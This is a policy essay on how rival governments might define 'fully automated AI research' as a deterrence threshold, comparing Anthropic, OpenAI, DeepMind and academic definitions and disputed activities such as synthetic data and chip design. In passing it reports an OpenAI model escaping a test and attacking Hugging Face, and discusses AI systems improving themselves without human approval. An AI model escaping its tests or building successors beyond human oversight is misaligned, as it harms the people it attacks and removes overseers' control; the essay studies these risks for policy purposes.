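# Defining fully automated AI research as a threshold between states

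## Why states might need a definition of automated AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems, to any degree, to develop and improve AI systems. Research is fully automated when it continues at about its usual pace with no human doing, directing or approving the work. Since 2024 some scientists and strategists have proposed that governments treat self-improving AI, or full automation, as a line between states, so that a country that crossed it could expect warnings, talks or even sabotage from its rivals. Such a line works only if governments that distrust one another interpret it the same way. At present they could easily interpret it differently, because people use "automated AI research" for anything from an engineer using a coding assistant to a laboratory that runs without people.

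### How people do AI research today

Most of the relevant work happens inside frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train AI models at or near the most capable level. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four stages. For example, a researcher might first come up with the idea that a model would learn mathematics faster if it saw easy problems before hard ones, and rank it against her other ideas. She then designs an experiment, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting or generating a dataset. Next, she runs the experiment. A small test may only require starting a program, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and staff watch it for signs of failure and step in when something breaks. Finally, she analyzes the results and uses them to develop her next idea.

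AI research requires decisions throughout, such as which ideas to drop, how much computing power ("compute") each team gets, and when to start training the next big model. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assigns hypotheses, priorities and the allocation of compute to research scientists, and coding, monitoring and bug-fixing to research engineers.

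AI has automated much more of the engineering in AI research than of the decisions that direct it. Staff at leading companies now hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some hand over all their coding, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But in the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say they know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Under full automation, AI would make those decisions too.

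### When AI builds better AI

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help improve themselves, and the improved systems then help with the next round. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process need not lead to an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also considers cases where the speed of progress only rises by some multiple, or where the gains soon fade.

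Chan, Winter and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. In their account, it starts with a much larger research workforce. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a job that takes a person a working day. That would amount to 20 million artificial researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The artificial workforce would then improve the software it runs on, which would make the workforce larger or better and allow it to make further improvements.

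Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on how fast good ideas become harder to find. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the effective amount of research labour. In the model that Chan, Winter and colleagues use, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour adds and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After full automation the labour is itself software, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A then rises over time only if λ is larger than β, or, put as a ratio, if r = λ/β is above 1. Historical estimates for three subfields of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. At the average of those estimates, and with nothing else in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

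This result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else gets in the way, as the paper acknowledges. For two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent interval for r includes values below 1, at which progress fades. Compute also grew fast in the years the estimates cover, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on hardware. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. A frontier training run can also take three months or more, however capable the researchers are.

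The experts at the Georgetown workshop did not agree either. Some expected compounding acceleration. Others expected a few tasks that are hard to automate to limit the pace, or people to keep finding new work that AI could not yet do. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away evidence against its view, so new data may not settle the disagreement in advance.

### What a rival stands to lose

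A government may worry about an intelligence explosion in another state even if it isn't convinced that one will happen. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that this prospect could tempt rivals to act first or threaten to. Secrecy adds to the danger, since companies use new models internally before they release them. The workshop participants could imagine AI research accelerating enormously inside a company with few outward signs until the resulting systems began to act in the world.

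AI systems that get better at AI research may not quickly get better at weapons engineering, because physical experiments take time, factories need supply chains, and the systems may need a lot of fresh data to do well in an unfamiliar field. This lag would give a rival time to catch up or respond, but a defence ministry planning for the worst case is unlikely to count on it.

Chinese official sources have voiced some of the same concern. In the AI safety framework it released in September 2026, the Chinese government warned of a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a piece on the dangers of an intelligence explosion, though jacquesthibs (2026) cautions in *Trump on superintelligence* that some may read it as the journal's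 own view rather than a change of policy.

### Two proposals for a line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five "red lines", limits whose crossing should trigger a serious response. The first in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", is that AI must not be capable of replicating or upgrading itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The ban extends to building new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so the rule also covers a model that builds its successor without changing its own code.

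The wording leaves open whether a system must lack the skill to build a successor alone, or may have that skill as long as locks and permissions stop it from acting until a person agrees. Requiring "approval and assistance" is also stricter than requiring approval alone, but the text doesn't specify how much assistance is enough. The scientists knew that work remained, since they called for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before the danger became real. They presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. However, the statement does not bind any government.

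A more forceful proposal followed a year later. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*: capable states would probably threaten to sabotage AI projects that they "perceived as imminent threats to their survival". This form of deterrence is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

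Much then depends on what a rival perceives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, points out in *Refining MAIM* that the red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is "not precisely defined". Hendrycks later gave an example in a post on X: "A fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". He added that such a process would probably take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. The appendix of *Superintelligence Strategy* lists "fully autonomous AI R&D" among critical capabilities, but a state could have that capability without running such a fleet.

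Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the comparison with nuclear weapons counts against mutual sabotage. Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, but a laboratory that automates a little more of its work each month never crosses an equally clear line.

### What a vague line does to deterrence

Suppose state A announces that it will sabotage any project in state B that reaches "fully automated AI research", but doesn't define the term. B's leading developer runs thousands of research agents, AI systems that carry out research or engineering over many steps, and its scientists meet once a week to choose research directions. B's officials think the meeting keeps the project below the threshold. A's analysts see research continuing day and night with hardly anyone in the building and decide that B has crossed the threshold, so A sabotages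 the project. Alternatively, the developer drops the meeting to save time, nobody in B's government notices, and B crosses a threshold it meant to respect.

A vague line weakens deterrence because state A misses some crossings and imagines others. Let G be what state B gains by crossing, L what it loses if A strikes, p the chance of a strike if B crosses, and q the chance of a strike if B holds back. Crossing is worth G − pL and holding back is worth −qL, so B has reason to hold back only when G is smaller than (p − q)L. Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is 30 and L is 100. With a clear line, p might be 0.9 and q 0.05. Crossing then adds 85 to B's expected loss, so B holds back. If a vague line lowers p to 0.5 and raises q to 0.3, crossing adds only 20, and B does better by crossing. False alarms hurt deterrence as much as missed crossings do, because a state that expects to be struck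 anyway gains little by holding back.

A vague threshold can be useful, because a cautious government might stay far from a threshold it cannot locate. This is easy when the threshold is a nuclear attack, since no routine activity comes close to one. It is harder with AI research, because developers use AI in their work every day and staying far from the threshold would mean giving up tools that their competitors have.

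### Capability, use and effect

A definition can be based on what AI could do (capability), what it is doing (use), or what results from it (effect). People switch between these without noticing. In *Automating AI Research*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) puts the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. He is forecasting a capability, a system that could build its own successor unaided, whether or not anyone lets it, although the phrase sounds like a description of how laboratories will work. Hendrycks's fleet of AIs doing research is an example of use, and an intelligence explosion is an effect.

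What AI can do, how much of the research it is used for, and how fast research progresses need not rise together. One developer might have a system that could run the whole laboratory but keep people in charge out of caution. Another might automate everything and see progress level off because it lacks the compute for experiments. A third might progress much faster while people still choose every research direction. Fully automated AI research is defined by use, since it requires that people have stopped doing the work, not just that they are no longer needed for it. Tests of capability and measurements of speed can therefore serve only as proxies, or indirect measures, of it.

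Capability, adoption and effects also arrive at different times. Capability usually comes before adoption, so Toner and colleagues treat benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as possible leading indicators and data on how companies use AI as lagging ones. Benchmarks are easier to repeat but less informative about real working conditions. Effects come last and may be the hardest to define. In a note to their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan, Winter and colleagues write that defining one precisely enough to detect is "tricky" and remains future work.

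### Five tests for a measure

A threshold between states is a stated value or condition that brings an agreed or announced consequence when crossed. Companies have written thresholds for their own use, but a threshold between states has to hold up even when a hostile party interprets it, and that requirement leads to five tests.

1. It should be precise. Two governments with the same facts about a developer should reach the same verdict, which takes a stated quantity, a unit and a period over which to count.
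2. It should resist gaming. If a developer can get back under the line by renaming a job or adding a person who clicks "approve", the measure will fall while the research stays as automated as before.
3. A rival should be able to see it. Much of the relevant data exists only inside companies, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that some of it is too commercially sensitive to share beyond auditors or a few officials. They have a company's own government in mind. A foreign one is a much harder audience.
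4. It should give warning early enough to act on. If a runaway process takes months, as Hendrycks supposes, then detection, argument and negotiation all have to fit inside those months. Setting strategy is likely to be among the last tasks to fall to AI, and Toner and colleagues warn that evidence of progress there may appear only shortly before full automation.
5. Both sides should be able to accept it. A treaty plainly needs consent. A one-sided threat does not, but its target still has to find the line possible to live with, or it has no reason to stay behind it.

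A definition that does better on one test often does worse on another. A low threshold gives more warning but also covers more ordinary engineering. Disclosing more data makes a developer easier for a rival to judge but also easier to copy. Even the modest channel for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 would need an agreed threshold for notification, the analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A threshold for automated research may be harder to agree on because, unlike an incident, automation may have no clear date.

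## Definitions already written by companies, researchers and legislators

In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, declared that it had crossed its own safety policy's threshold for automated AI research, although people there still set the direction of its research and approved the largest decisions. Under the policy, a large enough acceleration counts as crossing the threshold even if people remain in charge. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several groups of outside researchers have set different thresholds, so a laboratory can be over one and well short of another.

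### Anthropic: replace the staff or double the pace

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July. It contains two conditions for automated research, and meeting either one is enough.

One definition is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. This tests capability, so a model could meet it while every researcher at the company still had a job.

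The other tests for an effect, a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automation. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at double the rate it would have seen without much help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Finally, it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration.

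Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one, and those gains multiply. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18. Anthropic also warns against confusing this with doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

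Anthropic relied on the word "expect" in "observe or expect" when it said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two amendments to the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In the earlier one, dated 2 November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. But in the system card (a safety report on a single model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

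Zinner sees no contradiction, because the card is about one model and the prospectus about where the company's research is heading. That seems right, but it would be little help to a foreign analyst who has to decide whether the threshold has been crossed, because when a company crosses it based on its own expectations, outsiders have no event to look for.

Anthropic has announced a large acceleration, actual or expected, which the analyst might mistake for fully automated AI research. The company says it cannot yet do such research safely. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the earlier amendment, adds that Anthropic did not expect to be able to let Claude design and build the next frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight.

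### OpenAI: one-fifth of the time

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it helps as much as if each of the company's researchers had gained a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development.

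OpenAI gives two indicators for Critical, and again either is sufficient. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024.

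OpenAI's lagging indicator is much more demanding than Anthropic's figure. If AI cut the time for a generation from twenty weeks to ten, the pace of progress would double. That is roughly what Anthropic asks for, though the two are not exactly comparable because Anthropic measures overall capability instead of the time between models. Doubling the pace would still fall far short of OpenAI's indicator. The indicator also gives very late warning, because a developer that produces a new generation every four weeks for three months will be three generations further on before anyone can say that the pace has lasted.

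The leading indicator is supposed to deal with that, but it has no numerical threshold or test. As the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out, AI systems already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, so OpenAI needs to explain what it would count as a superhuman agent.

OpenAI promises a stricter response than Anthropic if the threshold is crossed. At its Critical level, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Anthropic promises more ambitious work on security, central logs of all critical development activity and published risk reports with outside review. It also recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

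*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). This implies that OpenAI had not yet reached full RSI. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached a different milestone, an "automated research intern". After the announcement, the forecasting service FutureSearch still put the chance that OpenAI would reach this milestone at only 43 per cent, because it was unclear whether the system was "autonomous" enough to count.

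These definitions may not last long. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Google DeepMind: two separate levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one "critical capability level" for automating machine-learning research and another for accelerating it. Separate levels are sensible because automation and speed need not rise together, and with a single level a rival would not know which had risen.

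DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as "CCL not reached", according to FutureSearch. In October 2026, FutureSearch put the chance that DeepMind would report a crossing before the end of 2027 at about 31 per cent.

In 2025 DeepMind described the danger as "the misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress" (quoted in Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*), but a rival state would worry at least as much about DeepMind using such a model as intended.

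### Definitions from outside the companies

The Beijing red lines of 2024 did not settle what counts as meaningful human approval, and Clymer and colleagues took up that question. Their work is useful here because they come from both sides of the rivalry, including Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan University and Tsinghua University as well as Redwood Research and Mila. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they proposed two thresholds.

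A developer crosses Threshold One when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". The paper defines this as the point where the developer would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. No developer is likely to test this directly, so the paper suggests tracking how much code agents write on their own, whether they can do tasks that take a human researcher weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. These measures would probably rise as a developer approached the threshold, but none would show when the developer had crossed it.

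Threshold Two concerns what AI agents could do if they were let loose. Agents cross it if they can improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities

- quickly, for example within a year;
- with less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training at the time;
- with no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

"Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The definition contains more numbers than any of the companies' definitions, but they don't make it easy to apply. The compute limit rises whenever frontier training runs grow, and at 100 times the frontier it would rule out very few projects. Letting such a process run to find out whether it was possible would be too dangerous, so everyone would have to rely on predictions. The authors think Threshold Two may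 never be crossed, because software alone may not produce fast and cheap improvement.

They did not design either threshold for use between states. They call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and the disclosures they recommend go from developers to their home governments.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defines milestones toward full automation by type of work. In the scenario, a "superhuman coder" does the coding in AI research better than the best engineers, and a "superhuman AI researcher" later does the whole job, including choosing experiments. No system has reached the second milestone as far as outsiders can tell, since Sarma and colleagues at RAND knew of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda.

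Pistillo and colleagues come closest to defining full automation in the strict sense. They use "handoff" for the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents, and they divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. Handoff is complete when agents develop their own successors "without any human direction, execution, review, or authorization". This requires both capability and authority, so handoff is incomplete if agents that could run the laboratory still have to wait for permission, or if the laboratory gives them permission before they are capable enough to use it.

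By that definition, no frontier developer has completed handoff, because people still set the broad direction of research and make the hard-to-reverse decisions. Pistillo and colleagues expect this to change soon and report that the companies foresee completing handoff in 2027 or 2028. The definition's weakness is that a single human signature, even one given without thought, could keep handoff officially incomplete.

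The conditions laid down by Anthropic, OpenAI and the outside researchers compare as follows.

| Definition | What it measures | Who decides | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: replacing research staff | Capability | Anthropic | Cost within a factor of 5 |
| Anthropic: dramatic acceleration | Effect | Anthropic | Twice the rate of progress |
| OpenAI: High | Effect | OpenAI | None |
| OpenAI: Critical, leading indicator | Capability | OpenAI | None |
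| OpenAI: Critical, lagging indicator | Effect | OpenAI | One-fifth of the time taken in 2024 |
| Clymer and colleagues: Threshold One | Use, judged by lost productivity | Nobody; developers watch the indicators | Half of technical staff |
| Clymer and colleagues: Threshold Two | Capability | Nobody | About a year; under 100 times frontier training compute |
| Pistillo and colleagues: complete handoff | Capability and use | Companies report to government, with independent checks | No human role at all |

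### Bills in the United States Congress

American legislators have started to write bills on the subject, but they focus mainly on what the government may see and do. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency authority. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would give such authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security. In August Representative George Whitesides announced a bipartisan bill to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI by monitoring self-improving AI systems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, judging by its title, targets superintelligence itself, but a developer could automate all of its research without having built a superintelligence.

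Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws, including the FRONTIER Act, mostly do not require companies to disclose how much of their research they have handed to AI. An official might therefore have to decide whether to use emergency powers without knowing whether anyone at the company was still reviewing the work. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a common reporting standard, and independent assessors to check what the companies report.

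A law of this kind would let legislators, rather than companies, set the definition, at least within one country. But companies can also end up using two definitions at once. Anthropic, for example, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its policy and addresses statutory meanings, such as the one in California law, in separate compliance documents.

### Why a company's own definition fails between rivals

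If the Chinese government adopted OpenAI's or Anthropic's definition as its own line and threatened to act when the company crossed it, it would have to rely on the company for the facts. The research organisation METR did what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment so far, at Anthropic, and even there most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check of how much compute went to safety also dropped out of the assessment midway. A foreign ministry could expect less cooperation than METR got. The company may not know the facts in time either, since Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not always notice accelerations promptly, according to UA.News.

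A more precise number would not solve this if it came from inside the company. OpenAI has since proposed that developers share limits on capability, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the perplexity figures OpenAI published come from its internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

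Even when the facts are public, the company judges whether they meet its threshold. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Fortune, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not warrant a Critical rating, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". Another interviewee thought that Critical might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. The published text allowed both readings, but OpenAI decides which one applies. Under its framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result.

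Self-improvement gets less outside scrutiny than cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, government institutes and private firms evaluated the biological and cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but no outside evaluator looked at self-improvement.

The company can also change the text. Anthropic's version history shows that it issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, one of which, in April, reworded the threshold for AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the February version as a much larger overhaul of a policy that had included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic defends such changes by arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and that a policy that could never change would soon be out of date. But a government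 that had based a deterrent threat on the February wording would have had to check by summer whether the threshold had changed.

Some of the rules also loosen when competitors press ahead. OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 so that it might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If developers in two hostile countries both adopted rules like these, each would need reliable information about the other's restraint to maintain its own, and neither rule provides that information.

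None of this means that the companies are lying. Anthropic's declaration in November is believable because it was awkward for a company about to sell shares. But a rival mostly needs to trust the opposite statement, that a developer has *not* crossed the line, and a developer can make that statement at no disadvantage to itself. Attaching a threat to the line would make that statement even harder to trust. Today Anthropic can announce a crossing and face more reporting and security work. If the announcement could bring sabotage from a foreign state, the company and its government would have a strong incentive to slightly lower their expectations of future models or to reword the test.

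## Which activities count as AI research

Two governments with full access to a developer's records could still calculate different figures for AI's share of the work, because they would first have to decide which work to count. Suppose a developer does 1,000 person-days' worth of work in a week. Building and testing new models takes 600 of those days, and AI does 480 of them. Running the data centres and building products takes the other 400, and AI does 120. AI's share is 80 per cent if only building and testing models counts, and 60 per cent if all the work counts. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the developer is above the threshold by the first measure and below it by the second.

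The other candidate measures need a boundary too. Comparing AI labour with human labour requires deciding who is a researcher, and adding up the compute that research agents use requires deciding which of a company's agents are doing research. Measured research speedup depends on whether a cheaper model counts as progress or only a more capable one.

### Epoch's list of tasks

O*NET, a US government database, describes about 1,000 jobs and their tasks. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier developer is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed for that job is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Almost everything an AI engineer does would fit that description. The database's designers had little reason to describe such a small occupation in more detail, because it has to cover the whole economy and they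 designed it before large language models existed.

Three researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, proposed a more detailed list in June 2026 in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026). They reviewed earlier studies and brainstormed to produce a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's _O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), a glossary entry, lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

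"Run" covers monitoring training and test runs and fixing them when something goes wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working and busy, and keeping the service that customers use stable. Epoch AI therefore counts as AI research some work that a government might call maintenance or customer service. Other tasks in the proposal include writing experiment code, choosing the next experiment and writing a memo on the main findings.

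The researchers split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They made especially fine divisions where a task calls for judgment, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training method. This rule is sensible for forecasters, but rival governments would have to agree on what AI will automate first before they could agree on a list of tasks.

Dividing research into narrow tasks matters because the time a task takes is a poor guide to its importance. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic laboratories. Their accounts suggested that planning and forming hypotheses are vital but fairly quick, while coding and debugging take much more of a project's time. A government that grouped these tasks together and counted hours would mostly measure engineering.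 How to rate and weight the tasks is a separate problem.

### The research that a draft treaty would restrict

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) needed a boundary for a different purpose, because its draft treaty would stop dangerous research whether people or AI systems did it. In the draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would restrict only research that "would materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or would make the treaty harder to verify. The draft gives four kinds of restricted research:

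- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the compute needed to develop it;
- ways of spreading training over many sites, outside monitored facilities, or of evading the treaty's limits on compute;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on applications such as drug discovery would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. A technical body would classify restricted research as monitored or banned and rule on unclear cases. Its director could move the boundary immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

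Scher and colleagues make the restriction broad because the compute needed to train a model to a given level has fallen about threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a project would need one twenty-seventh as much, so a treaty that limited compute alone would soon fail to cover dangerous training.

They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea" and that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They also say their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that it doesn't cover things like spellcheckers.

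For a threshold between states, the vagueness is a bigger problem than the breadth. Scher and colleagues point out that numerical caps prevent disputes over wording, and they cap training runs at 10^24 operations. But they put no number on "materially", "significantly" or "dramatically". A state could say in good faith that a technique that saves 20 per cent of the compute is not a dramatic advance, even though ten such techniques used together would save almost 90 per cent.

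### Disputed activities

A state can hide automated research in an activity that governments leave out of the definition of AI research. But a definition that includes the activity may cover so much ordinary work that automated research becomes hard to find.

The MIRI draft covers chip design partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to conceal. Another reason to include it is that a shortage of compute for experiments is one of the main things that could stop an intelligence explosion. If chip design didn't count, a state could use AI to relieve that shortage without changing its reported figure. However, much of this work happens in chip companies, and a new design has no effect until a factory has made the chips. It would make more sense to report chip design separately than to average it with work on models.

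Epoch's list includes data-centre operation, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also counts setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as part of building a frontier model. If the definition excluded data-centre operation, a state could describe agents that schedule, restart and adjust experiments as maintenance software. But if it included every technician who replaces a cable, the figures would show plenty of human labour even when no human researchers remained. The definition should therefore count deciding what the machines do as AI research, but not maintaining them.

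Synthetic data is training material that AI generates. Chan, Padarath and colleagues say it is increasingly important to AI research. A model that writes its successor's training material contributes a good deal to building that successor, and a state that left synthetic data out could hide that contribution entirely. Yet a model can generate millions of examples overnight, so if each example counted as work, AI's share would be close to 100 per cent even in a laboratory where people planned everything. A better measure would count the work of deciding what data to make and checking whether it helps.

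The same goes for reinforcement-learning environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks from which a model learns by trial and error. Whoever writes the tasks and scoring rules strongly influences what the next model will be good at. If this work did not count as AI research, agents could design all of a successor's training while the official research staff did little more than start the training run.

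Reducing the compute needed to run AI models lets a state run more research agents on the same hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's compute might support 20 million artificial researchers, and halving the compute per job would make that 40 million. A state that left such efficiency work out of its definition of AI research could double its research workforce and describe the change as a saving for customers. The MIRI draft doesn't make clear whether it restricts this work. Its article on restricted research mentions training methods, and only the commentary adds the algorithms used to run a trained model.

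Safety research is harder to classify. Chan, Padarath and colleagues count it as AI research, and there is good reason to, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for other work. If safety research were exempt, a state could also label much of its capability research as safety research. But a threshold that penalised automated safety work would discourage research that both sides should want. Excluding safety research would also make Anthropic look somewhat less automated. In a sample week in July 2026, it used about 6 per cent of the company's compute for AI research and development, but about 12 per cent of the AI-driven portion, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Governments could count safety research and publish its figures separately.

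Product engineering should count as AI research when research agents use the result. Most of it has little to do with building better models, and counting all of it would dilute the figure with work on billing pages and phone apps. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code are the exception. Developers sell them as products, but they also write research code, so a state that exempted product teams could improve its research agents unobserved.

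Epoch's list describes the workflow of a frontier company and leaves out academic work, so a university would be an obvious place for a state to put an automated project. Even a small project could matter. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so covering universities might be less of a burden than it sounds.

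Automated search for better algorithms has the strongest case for inclusion. A program proposes changes to an algorithm, tests them, keeps the best and repeats, and it can run for many rounds without human involvement. If this did not count, a state could describe the purest form of automated research as one long experiment. However, developers have used automatic search for years to tune settings such as how fast a model learns, and if all of that counted, every developer would have passed the threshold long ago. Adjusting numbers in a human-written design is different from rewriting the design, but many programs fall between the two.

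### Task, line of research, company or country

Governments also have to choose whether a threshold applies to a project, a company or a whole country. Suppose a country's developers do 10,000 person-months' worth of AI research a year, and AI does 30 per cent of the work on every project. One company accounts for 2,000 of those person-months, including 100 on a project to find better training algorithms. If the company hands that whole project to AI, AI's share of the project rises from 30 to 100 per cent, but its share of the company's research rises only to 33.5 per cent, and its share of the country's to 30.7 per cent. A rival watching the national figure would probably dismiss the change as noise, even though the project is the kind of work most likely to speed up everything else.

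A line of research is a more suitable unit than a single task, because an agent that fixes a bug without help hasn't done any research. A line of research is a series of experiments with a common aim, in which each result helps decide what to try next. When AI leads or performs every task in it, the line becomes a closed loop, in which results feed the next round without human work.

According to Mint, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development and was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. For a threshold at full automation, the finding about individual areas is more useful than the 26 per cent average, provided that the company measured the right areas.

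Using a line of research as the unit also has weaknesses. Developers decide where one project ends and another begins, and even a trivial closed loop on a few chips would cross the threshold. A minimum size would help exclude trivial loops. It should be an absolute number of chips rather than a share of a country's total, because a closed loop with 50,000 chips is just as powerful in a country that has five million others. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument about chips that escape monitoring, where the danger depends on how many there are and not only on their share of the world's stock.

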